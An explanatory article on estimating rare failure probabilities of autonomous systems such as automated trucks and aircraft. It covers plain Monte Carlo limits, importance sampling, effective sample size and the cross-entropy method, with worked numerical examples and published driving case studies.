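# Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing for estimating rare failure probabilities of autonomous systems

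## What is a rare failure probability, and why can plain simulation not measure it?

Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing use computer simulation to study autonomous systems that seldom fail. Engineers apply them to aircraft collision avoidance, automated driving and other settings in which software controls a machine over time. Importance sampling estimates how often the system will fail in operation, while adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way it can fail. Engineers need these methods because running the simulator many times and counting the failures becomes too slow to be practical once failures are rare enough.

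A mathematical proof of safety would make counting failures unnecessary, but such a proof is rarely possible for large systems. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that formal verification scales badly because it has to consider every possible execution. They add that in many applications nobody can design a system that never breaks its safety requirement. The remaining question is how often the system will break it.

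### The truck, the simulator and the disturbances

An automated truck on a motorway has to slow down in time when a car cuts in from the next lane and the traffic ahead brakes. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) includes a simulation in which a sedan cut in at short range, emergency braking followed, and the truck behind, which could not brake as hard as the sedan, ran into it.

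The truck with its driving software is the *system under test*. The simulator computes how the truck and its surroundings move from one time step to the next. A *disturbance* is any random input from the environment, such as the speed of the car cutting in, a gust of wind or an error in a radar reading. The *disturbance model*, written p, is the probability distribution of disturbances in real operation. Engineers build it from data or expert judgement. A *trajectory* is one complete simulated run, with all its states and disturbances. Most of the methods treat the system as a black box: testers feed in disturbances and watch the outcome without analysing the software.

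In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) built a disturbance model for this encounter. They extracted 403,581 lane changes from recordings of ordinary driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and described each by three numbers: the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap behind it, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. They fitted probability distributions to these numbers. Each simulated encounter begins with a random draw of all three. Because the other car holds its speed in their model, this draw determines the rest of the run. More detailed simulators draw new disturbances at every time step, so one trajectory may contain hundreds of random numbers.

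The last ingredient is the failure event, a rule that researchers choose for sorting trajectories into failures and safe runs. In the truck simulation, any gap under two metres counted as a collision. Zhao and colleagues counted a crash when the gap fell below zero, and separately counted "conflicts", in which the automated vehicle entered a zone reaching 30 feet behind the other car's rear bumper.

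### A probability of what, and per what?

The *failure probability*, μ, is the chance that a trajectory drawn from the disturbance model ends in failure. It is always conditional, but people often quote it without its conditions.

A failure probability depends partly on its unit, such as a lane change or a mile. Zhao and colleagues kept only the cut-ins in which the gap was closing, about 174,000 of the 403,581. If cut-ins with a widening gap never lead to a crash, dividing by all the cut-ins would lower the reported failure probability by more than half, with no change to the vehicle. Converting to miles also requires knowing how often closing cut-ins occur. In their data one occurred every 7.64 miles, so a truck that crashed in one of every million such encounters would have a crash of this kind about every 7.6 million miles. That conversion holds only for the traffic in which the data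 were recorded, and it leaves out every other kind of crash.

The failure probability μ also depends on the disturbance model. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) learned their model from videos of highway traffic. They state that the accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate the distribution of road conditions and human driving. If real drivers cut in closer than the modelled ones, μ is not the failure probability on real roads.

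Weapons raise a further question because they face an opponent who is trying to make them fail. A driver who cuts in front of the truck does not usually care what software it runs, but an opponent can study a weapon and choose the conditions in which it performs worst.

### Counting failures

*Monte Carlo* simulation draws N independent trajectories from the disturbance model, counts the failures and divides by N:

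estimate of μ = (number of failing trajectories) / N

Each run behaves like the toss of a very lopsided coin, and the variance of the estimate is μ(1 − μ)/N, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets out. What matters for a small probability is the error relative to μ itself. An error of 0.001 is harmless if μ is one half and ruinous if μ is one in a million. Taking the square root of the variance and dividing by μ gives

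relative standard error = √((1 − μ) / (Nμ))

When μ is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(Nμ), where Nμ is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of safe runs. About 100 failures give a relative error of 10%, and 10,000 give 1%. If μ is 10⁻⁶, collecting 100 failures takes about 10⁸ runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb, that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² samples.

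| Failure probability μ | Runs for 10% relative error | Failure-free runs needed to put μ below this value at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | about 10⁴ | 300 |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁶ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁸ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 10¹¹ | 3 billion |

At one second per run, 10⁸ runs take a single processor a little over three years, and 10¹¹ runs take more than three thousand. Extra processors shorten the time but don't reduce the number of runs needed. Stopping runs early saves little time, because a run can be counted as safe only once it reaches its time limit. In *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) recalls running simulations for about a month to compare computer-vision models that were right 99.99% of the time, a failure rate of only 10⁻⁴. For failure probabilities near 10⁻⁹, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024)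 estimate in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that plain Monte Carlo may need billions of samples.

In the cut-in study, crashes were about a thousand times rarer than conflicts, and plain simulation needed about a thousand times as many runs to estimate their probability. Zhao and colleagues wanted an estimate within 20% of the truth at 80% confidence, a fairly loose standard. Conflicts required 5,900 simulated encounters, while crashes required some 6.2 million, the equivalent of 47.1 million miles. Under their sample-size formula, these figures imply a conflict in roughly 0.7% of closing cut-ins and a crash in roughly 7 per million.

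### When no run fails

Tests of a good system often produce no failures, which makes the Monte Carlo estimate zero. That estimate isn't credible, but the failure-free runs still give an upper confidence limit on the failure probability μ. The chance of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − μ)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for μ gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators also rely on it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial, since their absence does not show that the drug is free of them.

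Crashes are rare relative to the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, so demonstrating the safety of autonomous vehicles through test driving takes a great many miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the research organisation RAND found that demonstrating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a fatal failure. This matches the rule, since three divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is 275 million.

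In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the driving software Autoware.Universe completed 108 cut-in runs without a collision and passed. If those runs had been independent draws from real traffic, the rule of three would put the collision probability below about 2.8% per cut-in, a bound thousands of times higher than the crash rate implied by the Michigan model. But the runs appear to be 36 set cases, each repeated in three rounds. The rule does not apply to cases that testers pick, so the result tests competence on those cases and does not bound the failure probability in traffic.

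The number of safe runs needed can depend heavily on the choice of bound. Corso and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality for the case of zero failures. It covers a much wider class of measurements than the rule of three but is far looser here. Ruling out a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ at the 5% level takes about 1.8 trillion safe runs with Hoeffding's inequality, against 3 million with the rule of three.

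### Bias and variance

Monte Carlo is *unbiased*, meaning that the average of its estimates over endless repetitions would equal μ for any N, even N = 1. Bias is the difference between that average and μ, while variance measures how widely individual estimates scatter around that average. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, so an unbiased method with a large variance can still be useless.

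*Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives an example with a true failure probability near 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Across 30 independent repetitions, most of the Monte Carlo estimates were exactly zero. To see why, suppose each repetition uses 10,000 runs. About 86% of repetitions will contain no failure and give an estimate of zero. Another 13% will contain one failure and give 10⁻⁴, nearly seven times too high. The average over many repetitions is right, but a tester normally gets only one, and no single repetition can come close to the true value because 10,000 runs cannot produce an estimate between zero and 10⁻⁴.

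### Three tasks that people confuse

Because plain simulation produces so few failures, testers use methods that search for them. These methods have different goals, which Corso and colleagues divide into three tasks.

*Falsification* means finding any trajectory that fails. For the truck, one set of disturbances that ends in a collision is enough, however unlikely. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the failing trajectory with the highest likelihood under the disturbance model, which is what adaptive stress testing aims to find. *Failure probability estimation* means computing μ, the total probability of all failing trajectories.

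A tester can learn very little about μ from success at falsification. A search may end in a crash on half its attempts, but this find rate depends on how strongly the search favours dangerous disturbances, and the truck may still crash in only one real encounter in a million. The probability of the most likely failure can also be a poor estimate of μ. If a simulator's only failing trajectories are one with probability 10⁻⁸ and 10,000 others with probability 10⁻⁹ each, then μ is about 10⁻⁵. This is a thousand times the probability of the most likely failure, because nearly all of the risk comes from the other failures, which a search for the most likely one would miss.

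Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the search tasks are worth alone. Delecki and colleagues object that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the failure space unexplored. Zhao and colleagues object that worst-case testing can expose a weakness in a vehicle's control system but ignores how often the worst case occurs, so it may be an unfair way to compare two designs. However, falsification needs no disturbance model. An engineer who wants to repair the truck can work from a single crash, which still happens in the simulator even if p is wrong. Certification is hard to do without the probability, because an authority that accepts some risk has to know how much. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, built one algorithm that carries out all three tasks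 but reports their results separately.

### How far ordinary runs lie from failures

Methods that make failures common need a way to measure how much they have changed the simulation. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

with an integral in place of the sum when the outcomes are continuous. In words, draw outcomes from P, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under P than under Q, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

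Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), which is about 0.02 nats, so a single toss hardly helps to tell the coins apart. Over 100 tosses of the fair coin, the evidence adds up to about 2 nats, so a typical record of the tosses is about seven times as probable under P as under Q.

The order of the two distributions matters. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin with heads on both sides, D(P‖Q) is infinite because P sometimes gives tails and Q never does, while D(Q‖P) is only ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Similarly, a biased simulation used for testing might never produce some kind of crash that happens in real traffic.

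Now let P be the *failure distribution*, the disturbance model restricted to trajectories that fail, and let Q be the disturbance model. Every failing trajectory is 1/μ times as probable under P as under Q, so the divergence is exactly ln(1/μ). For μ = 10⁻⁶, this is 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 for the coins. Importance sampling draws trajectories from a distribution much closer to P, then weights each failure to correct the bias.

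## How can biased sampling give an unbiased estimate?

Suppose that one cut-in in a thousand is very close, and that the truck crashes in one of every hundred very close cut-ins and never otherwise. The failure probability is then 10⁻⁵, and 10,000 runs drawn from the disturbance model will probably contain no crash. A tester can instead make half of the simulated cut-ins very close, so that about 50 of the 10,000 runs end in a crash. Very close cut-ins are 500 times as common in this simulation as on the road, so the tester counts each crash as 1/500 of a crash. The 50 crashes add up to 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the correct probability of 10⁻⁵. Plain simulation would need about five million runs to produce as many crashes.

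This method is called importance sampling. The tester draws from a distribution q, called the *proposal*. The factor 1/500 is the *importance weight*, which is the ratio p/q for that trajectory.

### The estimator and its proof

Let F(τ) equal 1 if a trajectory τ fails and 0 if it is safe. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

μ = Σ F(τ) p(τ) = Σ F(τ) [p(τ)/q(τ)] q(τ)

with integrals in place of the sums when disturbances are continuous. The last expression is an average over trajectories drawn from q. A tester can therefore draw N trajectories from q and compute

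estimate of μ = (1/N) Σ F(τᵢ) w(τᵢ), where w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

The estimate is unbiased because, by the line above, each term F(τᵢ)w(τᵢ) has an average of μ over draws from q. The mean of N such terms therefore also averages μ. This holds for any N and almost any q.

The estimate is unbiased as long as q is positive wherever a failing trajectory has positive probability under p. If q is zero for some of these failures, no run reaches them, and the estimate averages out to the probability of the remaining failures, which is too low. q can be zero for safe trajectories, since they contribute nothing to the sum. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier proposal violated this condition by putting no probability on one side of an approximate failure boundary. Real failures could lie there, so its estimates would have been biased. A tester who doesn't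 know where the failures are can keep q positive wherever p is, for instance by drawing some of the runs from p.

However, this condition is weak. A proposal that produces a particular type of crash only once in 10²⁰ runs satisfies it, so the estimate is still unbiased, but any practical number of runs is very unlikely to include that crash.

### The perfect proposal

The choice of q has no effect on the average of the estimate but a very large effect on its variance. For one weighted run, the variance divided by μ² is

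relative variance = (average of F(τ)w(τ)² over draws from q) / μ² − 1

and N runs give a relative standard error of √(relative variance / N). The variance is zero if every run contributes the same amount. That happens when q is the failure distribution, which Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, write as F(τ)p(τ)/μ. Every run then fails, every weight equals μ, and a single run gives the exact answer.

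The tester can't use the formula directly because it contains μ, the failure probability to be estimated. The tester could still sample from the failure distribution by running plain simulation for a very long time and keeping only the crashes. But the weights could not be computed from the crashes alone, because they don't show how many safe runs were discarded. Practical methods therefore look for a q that resembles the failure distribution and has a density they can compute.

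By the late 1940s, physicists were using biased sampling to estimate the chance that a particle would pass through a barrier. In 1953, Kahn and Marshall published the ideal method, which samples each outcome in proportion to its contribution to the quantity being estimated. Reliability engineers, who estimate the chance that a structure fails under load, later widely used a simple approximation. They find the most likely combination of inputs that causes failure, called the design point, and centre the proposal on it.

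### One example in full

Let a single disturbance X have a standard normal distribution, say a sensor error measured in standard deviations, and let the system fail when X exceeds 4. Tables of the normal distribution give μ = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The likeliest failing value is 4, so take as the proposal a normal distribution centred on 4 with the same standard deviation of 1. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

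w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

Suppose the first four draws are 3.2, 3.7, 4.2 and 4.9. The first two are safe and count as zero. The third has a weight of exp(−8.8), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the fourth a weight of exp(−11.6), or 9 × 10⁻⁶. Their sum divided by four gives an estimate of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is the right order of magnitude, though with so few draws this is partly luck.

The average of F(x)w(x)² over draws from q is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8. Dividing by μ² gives 5.5, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.5. The relative variance for plain Monte Carlo is (1 − μ)/μ, or about 31,600. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 450 runs sampled from q, or 3.2 million plain Monte Carlo runs.

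| Distribution sampled | Find rate | Relative variance per run | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 31,600 | 3.2 million |
| Normal centred on 4 | 50% | 4.5 | 450 |
| Normal centred on 8 | 99.997% | 11,000 | 1.1 million |

The last row shows why a proposal should not be judged by its find rate. With the centre at 8, nearly every run fails, but most of these failures are extreme ones that hardly ever happen under p. More than half of all batches of 450 runs contain no draw below 5. Those batches in effect estimate the probability of exceeding 5, which is about a hundredth of the probability of exceeding 4.

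Importance sampling saves more runs when failures are rarer. If the threshold is 6, μ is about 10⁻⁹ and plain Monte Carlo needs about 10¹¹ runs. A proposal centred on 6 has a relative variance of 6.9 and needs about 690 runs. Li and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth problems, centring the proposal on the most likely failure helps greatly, but the relative error per run still grows slowly as the failure gets rarer. The increase in relative variance from 4.5 to 6.9 is an example of this growth.

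### From one disturbance to a trajectory

The probability of a whole trajectory is a long product, with factors for the disturbances and for the responses of the software, the sensors and the vehicle. Fortunately the proposal changes only the disturbances. Every other factor appears in both p(τ) and q(τ) and cancels, as Delecki and colleagues show, which leaves

w(τ) = [p(x₁|s₁)/q(x₁|s₁)] × [p(x₂|s₂)/q(x₂|s₂)] × … × [p(x_T|s_T)/q(x_T|s_T)]

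where x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t the state of the simulation at that moment. The tester needs only two densities per step, so the method suits a black box.

The product is also the method's main weakness, because small mismatches at each step multiply and the weights become more unequal as the horizon gets longer. For example, a 20-second encounter with ten steps per second has 200 steps. As a simplification, suppose that in failing trajectories the disturbance at each step follows a normal distribution, and that the proposal uses the same distribution shifted by half a standard deviation. Measured in units of μ, the weights have an expected value of 1 because the estimator is unbiased. But the logarithm of the weight is a sum of 200 terms that average −0.125, so a typical run has a weight of about e⁻²⁵, or 10⁻¹¹. The expected value of 1 comes almost entirely from extremely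 rare runs with enormous weights, and a tester who hasn't drawn any of them gets an estimate far below μ.

### How many runs are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in general, the method needs roughly e^L runs, where L is the KL divergence from the failure distribution to the proposal. The ratio of the estimate to μ is close to 1 with many times more runs than e^L, but the estimate very probably falls short of μ with many times fewer. How many times more or fewer depends on how widely the logarithm of the weight varies among failing trajectories.

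Plain Monte Carlo fits the rule because its divergence is ln(1/μ), so e^L equals 1/μ, the number of runs in which one failure is expected. In the normal example, switching from plain sampling to the proposal centred on 4 reduces the divergence from 10.4 to 1.5 nats and e^L from about 31,600 to about 4. Estimates start to become meaningful at these sample sizes, and reducing the error to 10% takes roughly a hundred times as many samples in both cases.

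Two normal distributions with the same spread and means δ standard deviations apart have a divergence of δ²/2 nats. The divergences add over independent steps, so 200 such steps have a total divergence of 100δ² nats.

| Mismatch δ at each step | e^L for 50 steps | e^L for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1 | about 3 |
| 0.3 | about 9 | about 8,000 |
| 0.5 | about 500 | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |

Over 200 steps, a mismatch of 0.3 is workable but 0.5 is far too large, although both look small at any single step. With 2,000 steps, the mismatch would have to shrink to about 0.095 to keep the required number of samples at 8,000.

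These figures are thresholds on a logarithmic scale, and a tester shouldn't use them to decide how many runs to do. For the figure of 8,000, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 4.2 nats, which is a factor of about 70 in the weight itself. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that when this spread has no upper limit, as here, the estimate settles down only once the number of runs exceeds e^L by much more than such a factor. The proven guarantees are weaker still. In *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) calculated that for a closely related estimator, 95% confidence under Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem takes 6.55 × 10¹² times e^L runs.

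There is some disagreement about whether divergence or variance is the better guide. Under the variance formula, the same case requires about 66 million runs just to bring the relative standard error down to 100%. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider variance a poor measure for such long-tailed weights because it can greatly overstate the number of runs needed for good performance.

In the normal example, a proposal can be close to the failure distribution in KL divergence and still give an estimate with infinite variance. Beh and colleagues study the normal distribution that minimises this divergence. For a threshold of 4, their formulas give a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of only 0.22. Its divergence is 0.4 nats, lower than the wider proposal's 1.5, but the variance of its estimate is infinite because its tail falls off so fast that a very large X would receive a huge weight. Such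 draws almost never occur and contribute a negligible part of μ, so most estimates from a moderate number of runs would be good. Beh and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that once there are enough runs for plain Monte Carlo to work too, it may converge faster than this proposal. A tester who wants a trustworthy error bar has reason to prefer the wider proposal.

Importance sampling can still work over a long horizon. Li and colleagues simulated a small random system over 2,000 steps, with 4,000 random inputs, and centred the proposal on the single most likely failure. It greatly outperformed plain Monte Carlo despite the number of inputs. The number of simulations needed depends on the total mismatch, and their proposal had the right shift at every step. But their theory needs a smooth failure boundary, derivatives of the simulator and one dominant failure, and black-box driving software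 rarely guarantees any of these. If the chosen failure doesn't dominate, the shifted proposal can do worse than plain simulation.

A runway example by Lipkis and Agogino illustrates how a less exact proposal reduces efficiency. A formula gives the true failure probability as 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Ten million biased runs gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with an estimated standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, or about 40%. The same number of plain runs would almost certainly have produced no failures, but the biased runs were still far less efficient than the 450 runs of the textbook case.

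### Effective sample size

Since the true divergence and variance are unknown in practice, testers check the weights they have drawn. The usual summary is the *effective sample size*

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. The formula comes from finding how many equally weighted observations would give an estimate with the same variance as the weighted ones.

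The effective sample size can quickly expose a bad proposal. Owen wanted the probability that a software project of ten tasks with random durations would take more than 70 days, which happened in 2 of 10,000 runs of plain simulation. His first proposal quadrupled the mean duration of every task. In 10,000 runs, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one run had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date, drew 200,000 runs, and estimated the probability at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than that of plain simulation.

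In the second attempt, n_e was about 7,470, but Owen's estimate was as precise as one from about 240 million plain runs. People often read effective sample size as the number of plain runs that would give the same precision. That reading is badly wrong here, because 7,470 plain runs would produce an average of only 0.25 failures.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) explains such discrepancies by going through the formula's derivation. The derivation drops the event being estimated, so n_e is the same for a common event and a one-in-a-billion failure. If the proposal is p itself, all weights are 1 and n_e equals N, even if no run has failed. The formula also never gives a value below 1, so it cannot reveal an infinite variance.

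Their remedy is to account for the event of interest, which for a failure probability means applying the effective-size formula to the failing runs alone. In the normal example with 450 draws centred on 4, the failing runs have an effective size of about 82, consistent with the error of roughly 10%. The ordinary formula would make this excellent proposal look poor, because the largest weights belong to safe draws, which play no part in the estimate. For plain Monte Carlo, the corrected effective size is the number of failures.

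No version of the effective sample size can account for failures that the proposal has not produced. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes a test with eight well-separated groups of outcomes, in which the proposal matched one group exactly. The effective sample size was 98% to 99.6% of the number of draws, but the proposal missed 87% of the probability. In *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, Mousavi and Elvira (2026) find a similar problem when a method uses several proposals at once. The weights can look well balanced even though all the proposals are concentrated in one region.

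Other checks on the same weights share this limit. According to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025), a poorly chosen proposal may yield many failures with moderate weights, which make the sample variance misleadingly low. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest accepting a sample only if the largest weight's share of the total averages below, say, 1%. In their counterexample, the proposal chooses evenly among a million points, one of which holds half of the true probability. A sample of 10,000 will probably miss that point, in which case all its weights will be equal and the largest share will be 0.01%.

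## How does the cross-entropy method find the dangerous scenarios?

In the normal-distribution example, the tester could centre the proposal on 4 because failures begin there by definition. A tester of driving software doesn't know where the failures lie, and ordinary runs produce too few of them to show it. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997 for rare-event simulation, starts from near misses. The tester moves the proposal towards the most dangerous runs so far, then repeats the process with a stricter standard of danger until failures become common.

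### The algorithm

The method needs a danger score for every run, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles. It also needs a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, such as all normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The tester picks a fraction ρ, often 0.1, and uses the disturbance model as the first proposal. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw N trajectories from the current proposal and score them.
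2. Find the score that separates the most dangerous fraction ρ from the rest. This is the threshold for the round. If it lies beyond the point at which the system fails, use the failure point instead.
3. Discard the runs that fall short of the threshold, and give each remaining run its importance weight p/q.
4. Fit the family to the weighted runs. The best-fitting member is the next proposal.

The search ends once the tester has fitted a proposal at the failure point. The tester then draws fresh trajectories from this proposal and computes the usual weighted estimate using only these. The estimate is unbiased because the tester fixed the proposal before drawing them.

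"Best-fitting" means having the smallest KL divergence from the failure distribution P to the proposal Q. This divergence is the average of ln P minus the average of ln Q, both taken over failures. Only the second average depends on Q, so the best fit is the proposal that gives failures the highest average log-probability. The cross-entropy is the negative of this average. For a normal proposal with a fixed spread, the new centre is the weighted average of the disturbances in the runs that passed the threshold.

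The tester can compute this fit only from runs already drawn, so a group of failures that has not yet appeared cannot affect it.

### The normal example in three rounds

Take ρ = 0.1 and keep the standard deviation of the proposal at 1. With very large samples, the search goes as follows.

| Round | Centre of proposal | Runs that fail | Threshold | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 1.28 | 1.76 |
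| 2 | 1.76 | 1.2% | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% | 4 | 4.23 |

In the first round, the top tenth of the draws lie above 1.28 and average 1.76. In the third, the top tenth would begin at 4.60, past the failure point of 4, so the tester uses 4 as the cutoff instead. The final proposal, centred on 4.23, produces failures in 59% of runs and has a relative variance of 4.5, the same as the proposal centred on 4. The three rounds of 1,000 runs and the 450 runs for the estimate total 3,450, compared with 3.2 million for plain simulation.

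The weights in step 3 keep the search from overshooting. Without them, the tester would fit the next proposal to the current proposal's failures, which are more extreme than those the disturbance model produces. The centre would reach 3.51 in the second round, 4.64 in the third and 5.08 in the fourth, and would keep rising. Almost every run would fail, but the estimate would get worse.

A smaller ρ moves the threshold further in each round. With ρ = 0.01, two rounds are enough, but only 10 of 1,000 runs pass the first threshold, so the fit is noisier.

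The standard algorithm also refits the proposal's spread. With this refitting, the example takes five rounds, because the proposal narrows as it moves and the top tenth of its samples lies closer to its centre. The final proposal has a standard deviation of 0.22. This is the narrow proposal that Beh and colleagues analysed, and its estimate has infinite variance.

### Lane changes and aircraft

Zhao and colleagues believed they were the first to use these techniques to create safety tests for automated vehicles. Their cut-in model used the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, so that dangerous encounters lay in the long tail of each distribution. The search could then make dangerous values more common by raising the mean of an exponential distribution. They left the other car's speed as recorded and ran separate searches for low, medium and high speeds.

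When searching for conflicts, which depend on distance, the method made short gaps more common and hardly changed the times to collision. When searching for crashes, it mainly changed the times to collision, because the simulated car's emergency braking responds to them. An engineer could have guessed both results, so they are a useful check on the method.

Zhao and colleagues reported that their method was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster, but they measured this in miles. For conflicts, plain simulation needed 5,900 encounters and the biased simulation needed 364, about 16 times fewer. The 5,900 encounters represented 45,300 miles of driving, including the uneventful miles between cut-ins, while the 364 biased encounters covered only 16.4 miles. The ratio in miles is about 2,800, but most of it comes from skipping the uneventful driving, which plain simulation of cut-ins can also do.

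The reduction in simulation was larger for crashes. The biased encounters covered 4,020 miles, and each lasted at most eight seconds. If no vehicle exceeded 40 metres per second, the limit in the recorded data, there were at least 20,000 encounters. Plain simulation needed 6.2 million, so the method reduced the number of runs by a factor of at most about 300.

In 2016, Youngjun Kim and Mykel Kochenderfer used the cross-entropy method to estimate the risk of collision between aircraft. Like a cut-in, an encounter between two aircraft has an obvious danger score, which is the smallest distance between them.

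### Six vehicles on Interstate 80

The cut-in study biased two random numbers, whereas in 2018 O'Kelly and colleagues attempted a problem with about 500. They simulated roughly 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with six vehicles, one of which ran the driving software under test. One of the two driving policies they tested relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the other was a neural network that also received rendered camera images.

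The other five vehicles imitated human drivers. The researchers trained several neural-network drivers on recorded highway traffic, using a technique in which one network learns to drive while a second is trained to distinguish its driving from the recorded driving. They then fitted a normal distribution to the differences among these drivers. Each simulated run drew a new driving style from this distribution by sampling 404 weights in the last layer of the network. Each run also drew the starting position, heading and speed of every vehicle.

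The danger score was the smallest time to collision during the run, and a run counted as dangerous if this fell below a chosen limit. The estimates and standard errors below are for the lidar policy with ρ = 0.01, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Limit (seconds) | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 1.98 ± 0.89 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 8.06 ± 0.79 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 |
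| 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 |
| 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 |

The cross-entropy method reduced the variance by a factor of about 2.5 at the strictest limit and 4.4 at the next strictest (last two columns). It gave no improvement at 0.20 seconds, where about one run in 500 is dangerous even without it.

These comparisons leave out the 500,000 runs used for the search (100 rounds of 5,000), which came before the 100,000 used for the estimate. With all 600,000 runs, plain simulation of the lidar policy would have had a standard error of about 0.46 at the strictest limit, roughly half that of the cross-entropy estimate, so the search used more runs than it saved. The researchers used this policy mainly to tune the method, because its simulations ran about 15 times faster than those with camera images.

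The search took far fewer runs for the camera policy, at 20 rounds of 1,000. At the strictest limit, 50,000 further runs gave an estimate of (5.9 ± 1.8) × 10⁻⁵, against (11.3 ± 4.6) × 10⁻⁵ from 50,000 plain runs. Even counting the 20,000 search runs, the method needs fewer runs here than plain simulation to reach the same precision.

The cross-entropy estimates tend to be low. They are below the plain estimates at all four limits for the camera policy, and below the 1.3-million-run estimates at three of four limits for the lidar policy. The largest differences are about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, particularly if the same runs were used for several limits, but a proposal that misses some of the dangerous runs would also produce low estimates.

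The headline gain of 2 to 20 times is the increase in the number of dangerous runs the proposal produced. This increase also limits how much the variance can fall. A proposal that makes a rare failure ten times as common can reduce the variance by a factor of about ten at most, and only if all the failures have equal weights. The proposal centred on 4 in the normal example made the rare event about 16,000 times as common, which is why it could reduce the variance so much.

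The proposal on Interstate 80 could not raise the find rate that far because the researchers kept it close to the disturbance model. They let the average of each network weight move by at most 0.01 and kept its spread fixed. They also restricted the distributions of the starting conditions. With around 500 random numbers, looser limits made the importance weights numerically unstable. The limits also kept the simulated drivers reasonably human, since a search free to choose any values for the 404 network weights could have produced drivers that crash constantly and behave unlike real ones.

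The researchers still learned about the software from the proposal, which placed the other vehicles so that they boxed in the vehicle under test and made the vehicles behind it about 20% faster. Many of the dangerous runs were sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the vehicle, which gave side contact the lowest scores.

### Many dimensions

Chan and Kroese, in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, note that many random inputs also make cross-entropy estimates unreliable in some settings other than driving. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, attribute much of this problem to step 4, fitting the proposal.

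A normal proposal in d dimensions is described by d means and a table of variances and correlations. For 334 dimensions, this table contains 55,945 separate numbers. Beh and colleagues tried to fit it from 5,000 runs per round on two test problems with failure probabilities of a few in a million. The standard method did not converge on either. On a simpler problem with 100 dimensions and 10,000 runs per round, most repetitions broke down after the third round.

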